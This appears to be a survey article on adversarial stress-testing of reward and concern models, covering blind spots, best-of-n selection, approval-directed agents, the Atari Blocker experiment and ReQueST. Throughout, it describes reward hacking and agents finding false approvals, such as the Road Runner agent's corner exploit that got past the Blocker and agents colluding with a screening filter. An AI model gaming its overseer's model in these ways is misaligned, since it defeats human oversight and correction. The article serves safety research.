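# Adversarial stress-testing of learned models of human approval and concern

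## What approval models are and what counts as a blind spot

An approval model is a machine-learning model that predicts how highly people would rate something an AI system has produced or proposes to do, such as an answer, an action, or a plan. A concern model predicts whether people would object to an action and want it stopped. Developers use both in place of human judges to train other AI systems and to check what those systems do. The system being judged is called the policy, whether it is a chatbot writing answers or an agent operating a computer.

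Adversarial stress-testing is the deliberate search for cases that an approval or concern model accepts but people would reject. Researchers look for these cases partly because a policy rewarded for high scores can find them by accident, and partly because the errors show how the model scores behaviour unlike anything in its training data.

### Why a model stands in for people

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, takes far more trials than a person can watch. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) calculated how much human time it takes to oversee agents learning Atari video games and block forbidden moves. In Pong, the overseer needed 0.8 seconds on average to judge each observation of the game. Training a substitute for the overseer took about 120 examples of forbidden moves. A beginner agent attempted one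 in every 166 observations, so collecting the examples took about four hours. An agent that had already learned to avoid those moves would attempt one in roughly 100,000 observations, and collecting the same number of examples would take 110 days. Oversight therefore takes more time as the agent improves, because the mistakes worth labelling become rare. For a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, Saunders and colleagues estimated that the overseer would need a year or more.

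More hours would not always help. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) list outcomes that people struggle to judge: machine code, a corporate network, a folded protein, and a new gene whose effects on an ecosystem appear much later. A model trained on human judgments inherits this limit. People also have limited attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that programmers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from permission prompts. The company therefore argues for handing these decisions to a permission checker, a concern model that allows or blocks an agent's actions on the user's behalf.

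In each setting, people judge a limited number of cases, a model learns to reproduce their judgments, and the model then judges in their place the millions of cases that nobody looks at. An early essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, describes an agent that picks every action by predicting how an overseer would rate it after long thought. How well this works depends on how the model extends people's judgments to cases it has not seen.

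### A score for approval, a verdict for concern

Most approval models return a number. A reward model gives a single score to a response to a prompt, and developers use that score to train another model or select its outputs. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the usual construction as a language model with a small final layer added to turn its internal representation of the text into one number.

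The human judgments behind a reward model are usually comparisons. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts the gap between two scores into a probability that the person prefers the first:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and r is the score. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. Writing y⁺ for the response the person chose and y⁻ for the one the person rejected, the loss for one comparison is

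L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the choice the person made. Suppose a rater preferred answer A to answer B. If the model scores both at 1.0, it gives A a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If it scores A at 2.5 and B at 0.5, the gap is 2, A's chance rises to 88%, and the loss drops to 0.127. If those scores are swapped, A's chance is 12% and the loss is 2.127, so training pushes the model strongly to correct the ranking.

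The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy training, points out that the data therefore do not fix where zero lies. A score of 2.5 has no meaning on its own, and saying that a reward model "approves" of a response requires a threshold or another response to compare it with. The loss also constrains the scores only on the pairs in the training set. The model still returns a number for any other text, including gibberish, and a single score does not indicate that the text is unfamiliar.

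A concern model classifies each case as acceptable or objectionable. Saunders and colleagues built one they called a Blocker. While a human overseer watched, they stored each situation and proposed move with a label for whether the human blocked the move. They then trained an image-recognition network to predict the label. The network outputs a number p between 0 and 1, and the system blocks any move for which p exceeds a threshold. The training loss (cross-entropy) is −log p for a move the person blocked and −log(1 − p) for a move the person allowed. With p = 0.9, the loss is 0.105 if the person blocked the move and 2.303 if the person allowed it. Each case has its own label, so training doesn't require pairs of cases.

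Lowering the threshold lets fewer dangerous actions through but blocks more harmless ones. A permission checker's miss rate is the share of actions deserving a block that it allows, and its false-block rate is the share of authorised actions that it blocks. Saunders and colleagues wanted almost no misses and suggested starting with a very low threshold, then raising it until the agent could learn the game.

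A verdict also leaves out most of what a score measures. The overseers in *Trial without Error* were to block only what they found unacceptable under any circumstances. By that standard, a car may drive slowly while it learns but may not hit a pedestrian. A concern model can therefore be right to allow much clumsy behaviour that an approval model should give a low score.

### False approvals and blind spots

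A false approval is a case that the model accepts or scores highly but that people would reject. A single false approval may be a fluke caused by a mislabelled example or a near tie. A blind spot is a class of cases in which the model systematically gives false approvals without indicating uncertainty.

The idea comes from work on ordinary classifiers. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, give the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly in those pictures, so the model may rely on colour and ignore whiskers and noses. It will then label white dogs as cats with high confidence. An approval model can go wrong in the same way. If the more careful answer in every training comparison was also the longer one, the model could learn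 to reward length, and a long wrong answer would score well.

When a model's confidence is low, a developer can route the case to a person, but nothing flags a confident error for review. Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that confident errors cluster in particular regions of the input space. This makes searching for them worthwhile, because finding one misclassified white dog helps locate others. They state that their method depends on this assumption and on having features that can describe the clusters. If the available features cannot distinguish the failures from other cases, no search would beat picking cases at random.

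### The audit as a search problem

With these definitions, auditing an approval model becomes a search. Given a prompt x, a reward model r, a threshold T(x) and a reference judgment J (the verdict against which the auditor marks the model wrong), find a response y such that

r(x, y) > T(x) and J(x, y) = reject

For a concern model, the target is an action that the model allows and the reference judgment rejects. Scoring an action takes a fraction of a second, while a reference judgment may require a person's time. Lakkaraju and colleagues account for this difference in their version of the problem by limiting the searcher to a fixed number of requests for the true label and subtracting a penalty for asking. The searcher earns a point for each confident error found.

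Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, count an attack as successful if the reward model scores one response above another while the reference judgment ranks them the other way round. They found that two similar responses could pass this test by luck. So in experiments where another reward model supplied the reference judgment, they used a stricter test, in which the adversarial response had to score above the average for ordinary responses to the prompt and its reference score had to be nearly two standard deviations below the average.

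An output has to be both bad and highly scored to count as a blind spot. A search for high scores alone will also turn up some excellent outputs. Leike and colleagues recall move 37 by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. A reward model that scored that move highly would have been right. If the auditor searches only for bad outputs, the approval model may score them low too, and the auditor then learns something about the policy but nothing about the approval model.

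An odd output is not necessarily a failure. Text with no punctuation, or a plan nobody has tried, is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training examples. The model is more likely to make errors on such cases, but it may still rank them correctly. Disagreement between models is weak evidence of failure for the same reason. Bukharin and colleagues considered searching for responses on which two reward models differ most, but saw that this could find responses that both models score highly, only to different degrees. They changed the objective so that the second model's score had to be low.

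When a score combines several aims, it also matters why a bad case won. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, studied a robot controller whose candidate actions each received a safety score and a task-progress score, added with equal weight. An unsafe action could come out on top because the checker missed the violation, which is a prediction error, or because the checker predicted the violation but the progress score outweighed it. Even a perfect predictor would allow the second case, where the fix is to change the weights.

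The reference judgment can come from people, another model, or an answer key. The model is usually an LLM judge, a large language model that compares or grades outputs in place of people. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) mentions proof checkers and software test suites, which serve as answer keys for mathematics and code.

### Why good average accuracy is not enough

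The obvious way to check a reward model is to count how many held-out human comparisons it gets right. Huang and colleagues use a similar measure in their theory, the average squared gap between the model's score and the true score over the responses the policy ordinarily produces. A response that appears once in a thousand barely changes such an average. But developers usually use a reward model to pick the highest-scoring responses, rather than to score ordinary responses one at a time.

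The simplest way to pick an output is best-of-n selection, which generates n candidates and keeps the one the approval model scores highest. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 is bad but outscores every good one, and that the model ranks all the others perfectly. Best-of-n then selects a bad candidate whenever the batch contains one. The chance that all n candidates are good is 0.999^n, so the chance of selecting a bad one is 1 − 0.999^n.

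| Candidates (n) | Chance that the selected one is bad |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | about 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

The model is the same in every row. It would rank about 99.8% of randomly drawn pairs correctly, because only about one pair in 500 contains both a bad candidate and a good one. A test on 500 random candidates would include no bad ones 61% of the time.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value. The example assumes the error falls in the worst place, among the highest scores. A bad candidate with a middling score would do no harm at large n, since some good candidate would almost always outscore it. The important error rate is therefore the one at the very top of the model's range,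 and an average over ordinary cases is a poor measure of it.

Khattar and colleagues saw the effect in simulated robots. They added random errors of about 10 centimetres to the checker's predictions of where objects would end up. They saved 75 candidate actions at each decision and applied a rule that discards every action predicted to be unsafe and takes the most productive of the rest. The rule picked an action that was in fact unsafe in 95 decisions when choosing among the first 5 candidates, and in 161 when choosing among all 75. Some of that rise may come from how decisions were counted, because the count left out those where no candidate looked safe, which are more common when there are few candidates. The checker was also a physics simulator with deliberate errors, not a learned model of human approval, so the result is more relevant to selection than to what such models get wrong.

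More candidates still helped a little overall. Across all 60 tasks and three kinds of checker error, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowered violations from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an error-free checker, violations fell to 4.5%. An imperfect checker can therefore be useful on average, even as a growing share of the unsafe actions that get past it are ones it predicted to be safe.

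Another problem with held-out comparisons is that they resemble the training data. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) notes from earlier work that reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs. High accuracy on familiar inputs is therefore little guarantee of robustness. Two models with identical test results may have different blind spots, or only one may have a serious blind spot, and a developer can't tell from the test which model to use.

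## Approval-seeking agents and the first fooled overseer, 2014–2018

Before chatbots had reward models, researchers were discussing how an agent might exploit errors in human approval. The discussion began with a design for an agent guided only by predicted approval.

### An agent guided by predicted approval

In Paul Christiano's 2014 essay on approval-directed agents, which the website Arbital hosts, the human overseer is Hugh and the agent is Arthur. At each step, Arthur takes the action with the highest expected rating:

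a* = the action a that maximises E[Hugh's rating of a after reflection]

Hugh rarely has to rate anything. Because the ratings are hypothetical, one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs, and the imagined Hugh can have hours, assistants and powerful computers for each decision.

A goal-directed agent chooses actions for their consequences. In chess it would play the move most likely to win, while Arthur would play the move Hugh thinks best. Christiano accepted the drawback that Arthur acts only on ideas that look good to both of them. He preferred the design because its mistakes seemed easier to survive. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error and resist correction. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur just behaves carelessly, and someone would soon notice unless Hugh had approved of actions that hid the problem. The designers also have to decide less in advance, because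 Arthur can change its own reasoning, or even its overseer, whenever Hugh would approve. Hugh's task is also easier because he needs to judge only the next action rather than the whole future of the world.

Christiano also saw that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he didn't understand them, and that an agent maximising his approval might find and take those actions. Christiano suggested making the agent's internal reasoning approval-directed too. Hugh would presumably disapprove of a line of thought that looked for mistakes in his ratings, so the agent would not pursue it. Christiano thought the most important open question was whether anyone could build a capable agent this way, without goal-directed reasoning inside it.

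Accurate predictions of approval can still lead to bad actions if the ratings are badly designed. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. Christiano proposed that Hugh penalise a disastrous crossing heavily and excessive caution only lightly. If Hugh gave 0 to crossing a bridge that collapses and 0.995 to an unnecessary detour, the detour would have a slightly higher expected rating, even though Arthur's predictions would be no more accurate than before.

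In a later essay on Arbital, Christiano argued that even a rough model of approval would avoid the worst outcomes, because it takes only the vaguest understanding of people to predict that they would not approve of an action that kills them. By Christiano's account, Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI safety, disagreed because he thought a model might learn that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, fill in slightly wrong values, and recommend something irreversible. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction. He thought the dispute came down to how hard it would be for a machine to notice that the prediction was bad, or at least uncertain.

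In a comment on the essay, Ryan Carey noted that an optimising agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval rather than sampling from ordinary human actions. Actions close to what people ordinarily do may well be safe, but the highest-scoring action may be one that nobody foresaw. Best-of-n selection has the same weakness, since a rare error matters most when it receives the top score.

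### A second learner that challenges the first

Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* turns Christiano's idea into a procedure simple enough to write as code. It uses two separate learning algorithms. Learner A proposes actions, and learner B decides whether to challenge them. Each time the system has to act, it follows these steps:

1. The system asks A for an action. With 99% probability, it carries out the action and moves on.
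2. In the other 1% of cases, it asks B whether to challenge the action. If B doesn't, the system carries out the action and B receives 0.
3. If B challenges, the system asks a human operator to score both the proposal and the challenge.
4. The operator can call on more approval-directed agents to help find and weigh faults in the proposal. Every action these assistants propose goes to a challenger, with no 99% shortcut.
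5. The operator gives A +1 or −1 depending on whether the proposal seems good, and B +1 or −1 depending on whether the challenge was appropriate.
6. The system takes no action and asks A for a new proposal.

If the operator considers a challenge appropriate exactly when the proposal is bad, the payoffs are as follows.

| What happens | A receives | B receives | Does the system act? |
|---|---|---|---|
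| B never sees the proposal | no score | no score | yes |
| B sees it and stays silent | no score | 0 | yes |
| B challenges a bad proposal | −1 | +1 | no |
| B challenges a good proposal | +1 | −1 | no |

Training pushes A towards actions that the operator would score highly, so each proposal is in effect a prediction of approval. B earns a point only by picking out a proposal that the operator then rejects. Judged against the operator's verdict, such a proposal is a false approval. The scheme therefore rewards B for finding A's errors, and each one it finds becomes a training example for A.

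The payoffs also determine which errors B will report. If B estimates a probability p that the operator will reject a proposal, a challenge earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, while silence earns 0. B should therefore challenge only when p is above one half. It would let through a proposal with a 10% chance of rejection, however serious the fault. Raising the reward for a correct challenge to k lowers the threshold to 1/(1 + k), so with a reward of 9, B should challenge whenever p is above 10%.

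A receives no score unless B challenges, so if both learners overlook the same kind of fault, nothing in the procedure corrects A. The procedure also does little to prevent individual bad actions, because 99% of proposals go ahead without B seeing them. Christiano acknowledged that an operator can learn from failed attacks and fix the weakness only where a few failures are tolerable.

Christiano named three hopes that the scheme depends on. A must be able to explain its proposals nearly as well as it can choose them. The operator, with help from AI assistants, must be able to judge those explanations as if she were as capable as the assistants. And A must not be able to find actions that are useless but immune to criticism. On this last point, he distinguished attempts to deceive the operator, which B might rebut, from threats or attacks on her computer, which could secure her approval before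 B could object.

An earlier version included a slightly less intelligent filter, C, as a safeguard to screen what A and B wrote before the operator read it. Christiano removed C after realising that A and B might communicate with it through the text it was screening, so its limited intelligence guaranteed little. He called the reversal a possible "bad omen of surprises to come".

### Adversarial reward functions

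*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which Christiano co-wrote, presented a similar idea to machine-learning researchers more broadly. It described a learning agent as an adversary of its own reward function. The agent can gain by exploiting any flaw in the function that yields reward, whatever the designer intended. It normally has the advantage because it explores while the reward function stays fixed.

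"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggested making the reward function an agent that explores the environment for situations that the learning system rates highly and a person rates poorly. The paper compared this to generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fake images while another learns to tell them from real ones. A reward agent that explores for itself could find a false approval before the policy tried it, whereas Christiano's B can challenge only what A proposes.

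The proposal requires the checking agent to be "more powerful (in a somewhat subtle sense)" than the agent it checks. Amodei and colleagues did not define that sense or report an experiment. One reasonable reading is that the checker can be worse at the task, as long as it finds flaws in the reward before the other agent does.

Amodei and colleagues expected learned reward functions to need this kind of checking, because abstract aims require learned concepts and neural networks can fail badly on adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to cause errors. An agent can exploit a reward function with many input dimensions if its values are absurdly high along just one of them. They also considered averaging several reward functions or taking the lowest score, but noted that some bad behaviour might fool them all. Another option was the trip wire, a planted weakness that developers monitor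 to see whether the agent exploits it. A capable agent might recognise the trip wire and avoid it while doing harm elsewhere.

### The nearest failure not yet covered

Suppose the search works and gives a developer a list of false approvals. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives a reason to expect that correcting them one at a time will fail. An agent ranks plan X highest, and the developer adds a penalty P meant to cover X and everything like it. The agent may then choose X′, the plan most similar to X that P misses, because whatever made X score well probably makes X′ score well too.

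The argument applies when an agent searches for high-scoring plans in a domain with too many alternatives to list. In noughts and crosses, a developer can forbid the centre square and check every other square, but a developer who forbids an agent to make people happy by giving them heroin cannot list every other drug or trick with the same effect.

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Stuart Armstrong describes a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its developers forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and they extend the ban one color at a time. Armstrong proposes treating these patches as training examples, so that the robot learns not to break any vases. He also hopes that rules such as "Don't vacuum the cat" and "Don't use bleach on paintings" might teach a system not to imprison small children. He leaves open whether enough examples could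 do this without teaching the system to manipulate people instead.

A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gave the real example of Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program, which designed fleets for a naval war game. The rules required each side to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko suggested using warships for this, so that damaged ships at the front could swap places with fresh ones at the rear. The tournament directors changed the rule for 1982, but this created more loopholes than it closed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself to keep the rest of the fleet agile. However, Eurisko was exploiting written rules, whereas a learned model might generalise from one correction to many similar cases.

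Another commenter gave a reason to expect this. Neural networks tend to generalise well to new images, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of forbidden colours. Someone replied that this helps only when the intended rule is the simpler one. If people give rewards by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits the data may be the wrong one, "reward comes from the button". Whether learned patches work therefore depends on which rule is easiest for the model to learn, and the vase example doesn't show which rule that is for human approval in general.

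A commenter under Armstrong's post gave the most direct answer to the argument. Suppose a developer has a reward program that returns scores between 0 and 1 and is correct except for some vulnerabilities, which score 1 but should score 0. Suppose also that the developer can sample vulnerabilities about as effectively as the agent can. The developer could then train a new reward model on sampled vulnerabilities, labeled −1, and on the agent's own actions, labeled with the old program's scores. The commenter likened this to adversarial training and red teams, but admitted that it "doesn't quite work as stated".

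A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the second supposition. Whenever the agent exploits a vulnerability, the old program adds an example labelled 1. When the developer samples the same vulnerability, the label is −1. A model that minimises squared error learns the average label. If the two kinds of example are equally common, the average is 0, which is correct. If the agent's examples are n times as common as the developer's, the average is

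(n − 1) / (n + 1)

The new model scores the vulnerability at 0.5 with n = 3 and at 0.8 with n = 9. The method therefore fails when the agent searches better than the developer, which is when the developer most needs it. It also assumes that the developer can recognise a vulnerability after finding one, and that the new model will generalise to variants nobody sampled.

Another participant in the thread asked what to do when people cannot recognise the error. One proposal was to score each situation by how familiar it is to people. The system would trust human judgments in familiar situations. In moderately unfamiliar ones, it would learn from cases where people realised after careful thought that their first verdict was wrong. It would then extrapolate from those corrections to situations so strange that careful thought would not reveal the mistake. The objection was that this extrapolation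 needs good prior assumptions about what correct judgments look like, and nobody can check those assumptions by isolating a person for 500 years to think.

### Training a substitute for a human overseer

In 2017 Saunders and colleagues trained a concern model, the Blocker, on a person's decisions to allow or block moves. They then let an agent play against this overseer in three Atari games, one of which rewarded the agent for getting past it.

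The experiment had three stages. First, Saunders or Sastry watched a new agent play a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic move, the human overseer substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty instead of its usual reward. Next, the researchers paused the game to train the Blocker. Finally, the Blocker took over as overseer for 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

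Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers had to choose some. They picked outcomes that a player can avoid at the last moment, which meant the overseer needed no skill at the game. An agent without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
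| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 without oversight |

In Pong, the Blocker also worked on agents it had not seen in training, including agents with different designs and one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It stopped every attempt to enter the zone and still let the agents master the game. But the boundary in Pong is simple, because whether a move is catastrophic depends on the position of a single paddle.

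Saunders and colleagues also tested whether an agent could learn to avoid catastrophes from penalties alone. In Pong they made the penalty larger than anything the agent could gain from the rest of the game, and after the period of human oversight they stopped blocking its moves. The agent learned to avoid most catastrophes but kept causing some, probably because it forgot what it had learned. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic move varied between one in a billion and 0.3 as training continued. With learning and random choice both switched on, an agent attempted 0.012 catastrophes per episode. The rate fell to 0.003 with learning switched off, and to zero with random choice switched off as well. An overseer therefore has to stay in place while an agent is learning, because the agent will keep attempting catastrophes.

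### The exploit in Road Runner

In Road Runner, the player's bird runs from a coyote, collects birdseed, and loses a life if the coyote touches it. Reinforcement-learning agents were already known to exploit the game by dying at the right moment on Level 1, which let them replay part of the level and earn more points than on the harder Level 2. The game thus rewarded the agent for deaths that the Blocker was meant to prevent.

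With the early version of the Blocker, the death rate was very low at first, apart from occasional spikes. After 16 million frames, it climbed almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the Blocker was still stopping the usual trick, but the agent had found another, which was to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote.

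Saunders and colleagues describe this as a random search for adversarial examples. The agent had no model of the Blocker and no instructions to attack it. It tried moves at random, the Blocker let some fatal ones through, and the game's reward reinforced them. The earlier spikes looked different because the agent scored worse when it died more often, so it was finding the Blocker's misses by accident and not benefiting from them.

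The new exploit partly fits the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument. It had the same purpose as the blocked trick, which was to die and replay the level, but it did not look similar. The researchers thought it fooled the network because the top of the screen looks different from the other places where the bird can be. A new strategy can be almost the same as a blocked one to the agent and still be far outside the Blocker's training examples.

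The researchers then found mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 frames on which they had trained the Blocker, partly by looking for frames where the Blocker disagreed with the human label. They spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and retrained the network. The average death rate fell from one death per 500 frames to one per 10,000.

Contradictory training data probably contributed to the Blocker's failure, because correcting old labels should not have helped so much if the only problem had been that the corner was unfamiliar. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes, since nobody tested the corrected Blocker on the corner strategy alone. The aim had been zero deaths, but after the correction there was still one in every 10,000 frames.

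A test on held-out data would have given little warning, because the held-out examples came from the agent's first hours of play, before the corner strategy existed. Human oversight ended once the Blocker did well on those examples. Saunders and colleagues suggested using agents that seek out catastrophes early, so that the overseer could label them before they became rare. From 2019, other researchers searched for such cases in imagined behaviour, before the agent acted. Saunders and colleagues also suggested calling the human back when the agent reaches an unfamiliar situation, but the mechanism that decides when to call must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

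### Finding confident errors with few labels

The Road Runner agent found the Blocker's error because the game rewarded it for doing so. A year earlier, Lakkaraju and colleagues had designed a method for deliberately searching for errors that ordinary classifiers make with high confidence. The method treats the classifier as a black box and needs only its answers and confidence scores, a pool of unlabelled cases, and someone who can supply a limited number of true labels.

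The method first divides the pool into groups of cases that have similar features and received similar confidence scores. A short description defines each group. In the cats-and-dogs example, one group contained mostly white chihuahuas, another white cats and a third brown dogs.

The search then has to decide which group to sample next. Lakkaraju and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. After one draw from each group, the algorithm picks the group with the largest value of

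average payoff so far + bonus for uncertainty

The bonus is larger for groups the algorithm has rarely sampled, so it keeps checking them while also returning to productive groups. In the image experiment, each label subtracted 0.2 points, so a confident error scored 0.8 and a correct classification scored −0.2. Since every draw removes a case from its group, the algorithm gives older results less weight as a group empties.

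They tested the method on about 25,000 images of cats and dogs, after removing every dog that was not black from the training half. The method searched the test images that the classifier had labeled as cats with confidence above 0.65, and could request the true labels for a fifth of them. It often sampled white chihuahuas and brown dogs but rarely sampled white cats, because the training data included such cats and the classifier was usually right about them.

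One comparison method chose the cases the classifier was least sure of. Two others had access to the training data and chose the images least like it. All three did worse than the new method, which had no such access, so verdicts on similar cases were a better guide to errors than low confidence or unfamiliarity.

The search works only on cases that someone has already collected. It could have found the corner exploit if the pool had contained recordings of it, but it could not have generated the exploit. An agent or another generator can produce new cases, although an agent in training produces only those its reward leads it to.

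### Situations the agent cannot tell apart

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that lack the information they need, whereas the cats-and-dogs classifier had it but did not use it. The paper's example is a driving agent trained in a simulator without ambulances. On a real road, scenes with and without an ambulance look the same to the agent, so it drives on confidently in both. Further training in that simulator will not teach it to pull over.

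A situation as the agent represents it is a blind spot if the action the agent takes there would be unacceptable in at least one real situation that the agent represents the same way. Approval models have the same problem. A reward model that receives a report without the data behind it must give the same score to an honest report and a fabricated one with identical wording. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a cleaning robot exploits a similar gap by closing its eyes, because its reward function doesn't distinguish a clean office from one the robot isn't looking at.

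Under this definition, one unacceptable action proves that a blind spot exists, but no number of acceptable actions can rule one out. If an ambulance is present in 1% of the scenes that look alike, 100 random checks of those scenes will find only acceptable actions 37% of the time.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained a second model to predict an agent's blind spots, so that the agent could ask for help in those situations. This approach can work only if the feature the agent is missing correlates with something it observes. A vehicle's size, for example, may help indicate whether it is an ambulance. The training labels came from an oracle, a simulated expert with access to the missing feature. Depending on the condition, the oracle judged randomly chosen situations, demonstrated the task, or watched the agent and corrected unacceptable actions.

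The blind-spot model's performance depended heavily on the kind of feedback used to train it. In the game Catcher, the agent had learned to move towards falling fruit, but some of the new fruit was bad and the agent couldn't tell which. A skilled demonstrator stays away from bad fruit, so its demonstrations contain almost no examples of the dangerous situations near it. Corrections are made while the agent itself is acting, so they include those situations. When the oracle objected only to serious mistakes, the model trained on corrections reached an F1 score of 0.520 on unseen situations. (F1 combines the share of blind spots found with the share of alarms that were right, and 1 is perfect.) The model trained on demonstrations, with the oracle reviewing each point where its action differed from the agent's, reached 0.152.

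In a version of FlappyBird, the bird had to fly low near copper pipes but could not tell copper from steel. The table gives the results with the same lenient oracle.

| How the agent decided when to ask for help | Reward | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asked | −316 | 0% |
| Model trained on reviewed demonstrations | −373 | 5% |
| Model trained on unreviewed demonstrations | −186 | 23% |
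| Model trained on corrections | −125 | 14% |
| Always asked | 13 | 100% |

The agent performed worse with the reviewed demonstrations than it would have if it had never asked for help. The oracle had judged the agent's early moves acceptable, so the agent didn't ask for help there, and it flew too high in places that no demonstration had covered. Unreviewed demonstrations worked better because the model counted every difference from the expert as a warning, so the agent asked more often. Expert behaviour alone poorly predicted where a less capable agent would go wrong.

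A follow-up, *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021), instead inferred from an agent's behaviour which features the agent could not observe. In one test, a simulated agent could not tell red from green. The method identified the missing feature and could also estimate what the agent assumed in its place, for example that an unseen colour was green. When 30% of the agent's actions were random, a version of the method that did not account for noise wrongly attributed random actions to additional blind spots.

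## Searching imagined behaviour before an agent acts, 2019–2022

The overseers in the Atari experiments could label a catastrophic move only after an agent had attempted it, and the Blocker's worst failure came after they had stopped watching. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2020), first released in December 2019, introduced a method that searches for errors earlier. The method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation), generates behaviour in a learned simulation, has a person label it, and corrects the reward model before any agent acts on its scores.

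### How ReQueST works

A trajectory is a sequence of situations with the actions that lead from one to the next, such as a few seconds of driving. ReQueST uses two learned models. The environment model predicts how an episode might start and what each action would lead to. The reward model predicts how a person would label each step. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train the environment model on recorded trajectories, which can be random movements or an expert's safe demonstrations.
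2. Construct a trajectory inside the environment model that would be especially useful to have labelled.
3. Ask the user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Retrain the reward model on all the labels so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the user is satisfied with the reward model.
6. Deploy an agent that uses the environment model to plan ahead and picks the actions with the highest predicted reward.

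In step 2, the program starts with a trajectory and improves it by gradient descent. Both models are neural networks, so the program can calculate how a small change at one step would affect the predicted reward several steps later. ReQueST creates its own cases, whereas Lakkaraju and colleagues could search only a pool of existing images.

Reddy and colleagues choose each trajectory τ to maximise

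J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J(τ) measures how useful the labels would be. The second term keeps the trajectory plausible. With s for situations and a for actions, the environment model gives the trajectory the probability

p(τ) = p(s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The constant λ sets how much plausibility counts. Suppose a car follows a bend in trajectory A, with predicted reward J = 10 and log p = −5. In trajectory B, the car jumps from one stretch of road to another, with J = 30 and log p = −50. With λ = 0, the search picks B. With λ = 1, it picks A, because J + λ log p is 5 for A and −20 for B. The choice switches at λ = 20/45, or about 0.44. If λ is infinite, the trajectory must follow the environment model exactly.

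The formula penalises impossible consequences but not unusual actions, because p(τ) has no term for how often anyone takes a given action. A bizarre plan therefore receives no extra penalty if the environment model assigns high probability to its results. This suits a search for unfamiliar behaviour, but the environment model was trained on few bizarre actions and is least reliable at predicting their results.

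### Four kinds of query

ReQueST uses four versions of J, each producing a different kind of query for the user. Reddy and colleagues published videos of the results in Car Racing, a simple video game.

| What the search maximises | What the labels can reveal | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, measured across several reward models | Cases that the existing labels leave open | Drove to the edge of the road and slowed down |
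| Predicted reward | Behaviour that the reward model overrates | Drove along the road and took a bend |
| Predicted reward with the sign reversed | Behaviour that the reward model underrates, and examples of real danger | Left the road as quickly as possible |
| Novelty | Errors in places where there are no labels, whatever the predicted reward | Stayed still |

The query for the highest predicted reward is a direct search for false approvals. It searches for the behaviour that an agent planning with the same two models would rate highest. If the user labels that behaviour unsafe, the search has found a false approval, and the label becomes a training example that corrects it. Because the query searches only for high scores, it can also return good behaviour. In the Car Racing videos, made with a fully trained reward model, the reward-maximising query showed competent driving.

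This query also partly addresses a problem with the earlier proposal to train on sampled vulnerabilities, which works only if the developer can find them about as well as the agent can. In ReQueST, the developer's search and the agent's planning use the same models and optimise the same score.

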